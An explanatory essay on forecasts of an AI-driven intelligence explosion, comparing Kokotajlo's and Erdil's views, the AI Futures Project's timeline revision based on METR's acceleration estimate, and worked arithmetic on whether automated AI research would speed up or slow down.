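An intelligence explosion here means that AI improves AI so quickly that it becomes better than any human expert. The forecasts are about different events, so their dates aren't directly comparable. AI could automate AI research years before it automates all other work.

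Only Patel gives mathematics a central role, writing that the speed of its progress was a very important reason for changing his mind. The AI Futures Project's earlier *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) instead used the length of coding tasks AI can do, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The group's timelines had hardly changed by August. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, but the group gave METR's November report as the reason for its large revision.

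The revision starts from an estimate of how much AI alone sped up progress, which we can roughly reconstruct. The main estimate is that progress became 1.9 times as fast, an increase of 0.9 over the old pace. Attributing 80% of that increase to AI gives about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues use the same figure and calculate that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But if the true acceleration was 1.3 times, which would not have surprised METR, the same calculation gives only 1.24. That would be in line with what Greenblatt had expected and would remove much of the reason for the revision.

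Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who expects Claude to lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and perhaps to come close to automating it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the share of work Claude leads will keep growing as it did in 2026, but the last tasks left to people may be much harder to automate than the first quarter of the work.

### Where Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree

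Erdil and Kokotajlo have seen the same results, and both think an intelligence explosion is likely enough that the world needs a plan. Erdil says their biggest disagreement is about a "software-only singularity", in which AI could keep improving itself very quickly with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed real data, because each generation would use them much more efficiently. This would have to continue through many orders of magnitude to produce, for example, ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify high confidence.

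Kokotajlo thinks that AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects the weaknesses of current models, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly after that. Erdil's timeline is slower, so such weaknesses could last much longer.

Two people can agree that AI will automate AI research and still expect very different results. Suppose, for example, that automated researchers double the efficiency of AI in six months, which doubles the available research labour. The next doubling is harder and takes 1.5 times as much work.

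- If only labour matters, the next doubling takes 6 × 1.5/2 = 4.5 months and the one after that about 3.4 months. Progress gets faster and faster.
- If experiments matter equally and the supply of chips is fixed, twice the labour raises the pace by only √2, or about 1.41. The next doubling takes 6 × 1.5/1.41 ≈ 6.4 months and the one after that about 6.8 months. Progress slows down.

The mathematics results provide little evidence about which case is closer to the truth. They show that AI can solve very hard problems when it can test its attempts with little time and computing, which supports the first two steps of Patel's argument. They don't show how quickly improvements in AI become harder to find, or to what extent better ideas can replace experiments.

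For 2027, Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence, while Erdil predicts AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online video game store, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. Impressive new abilities would therefore not be enough to show that Erdil is wrong. A more informative test would be whether AI progress keeps accelerating at a company whose computing power is growing no faster than before.
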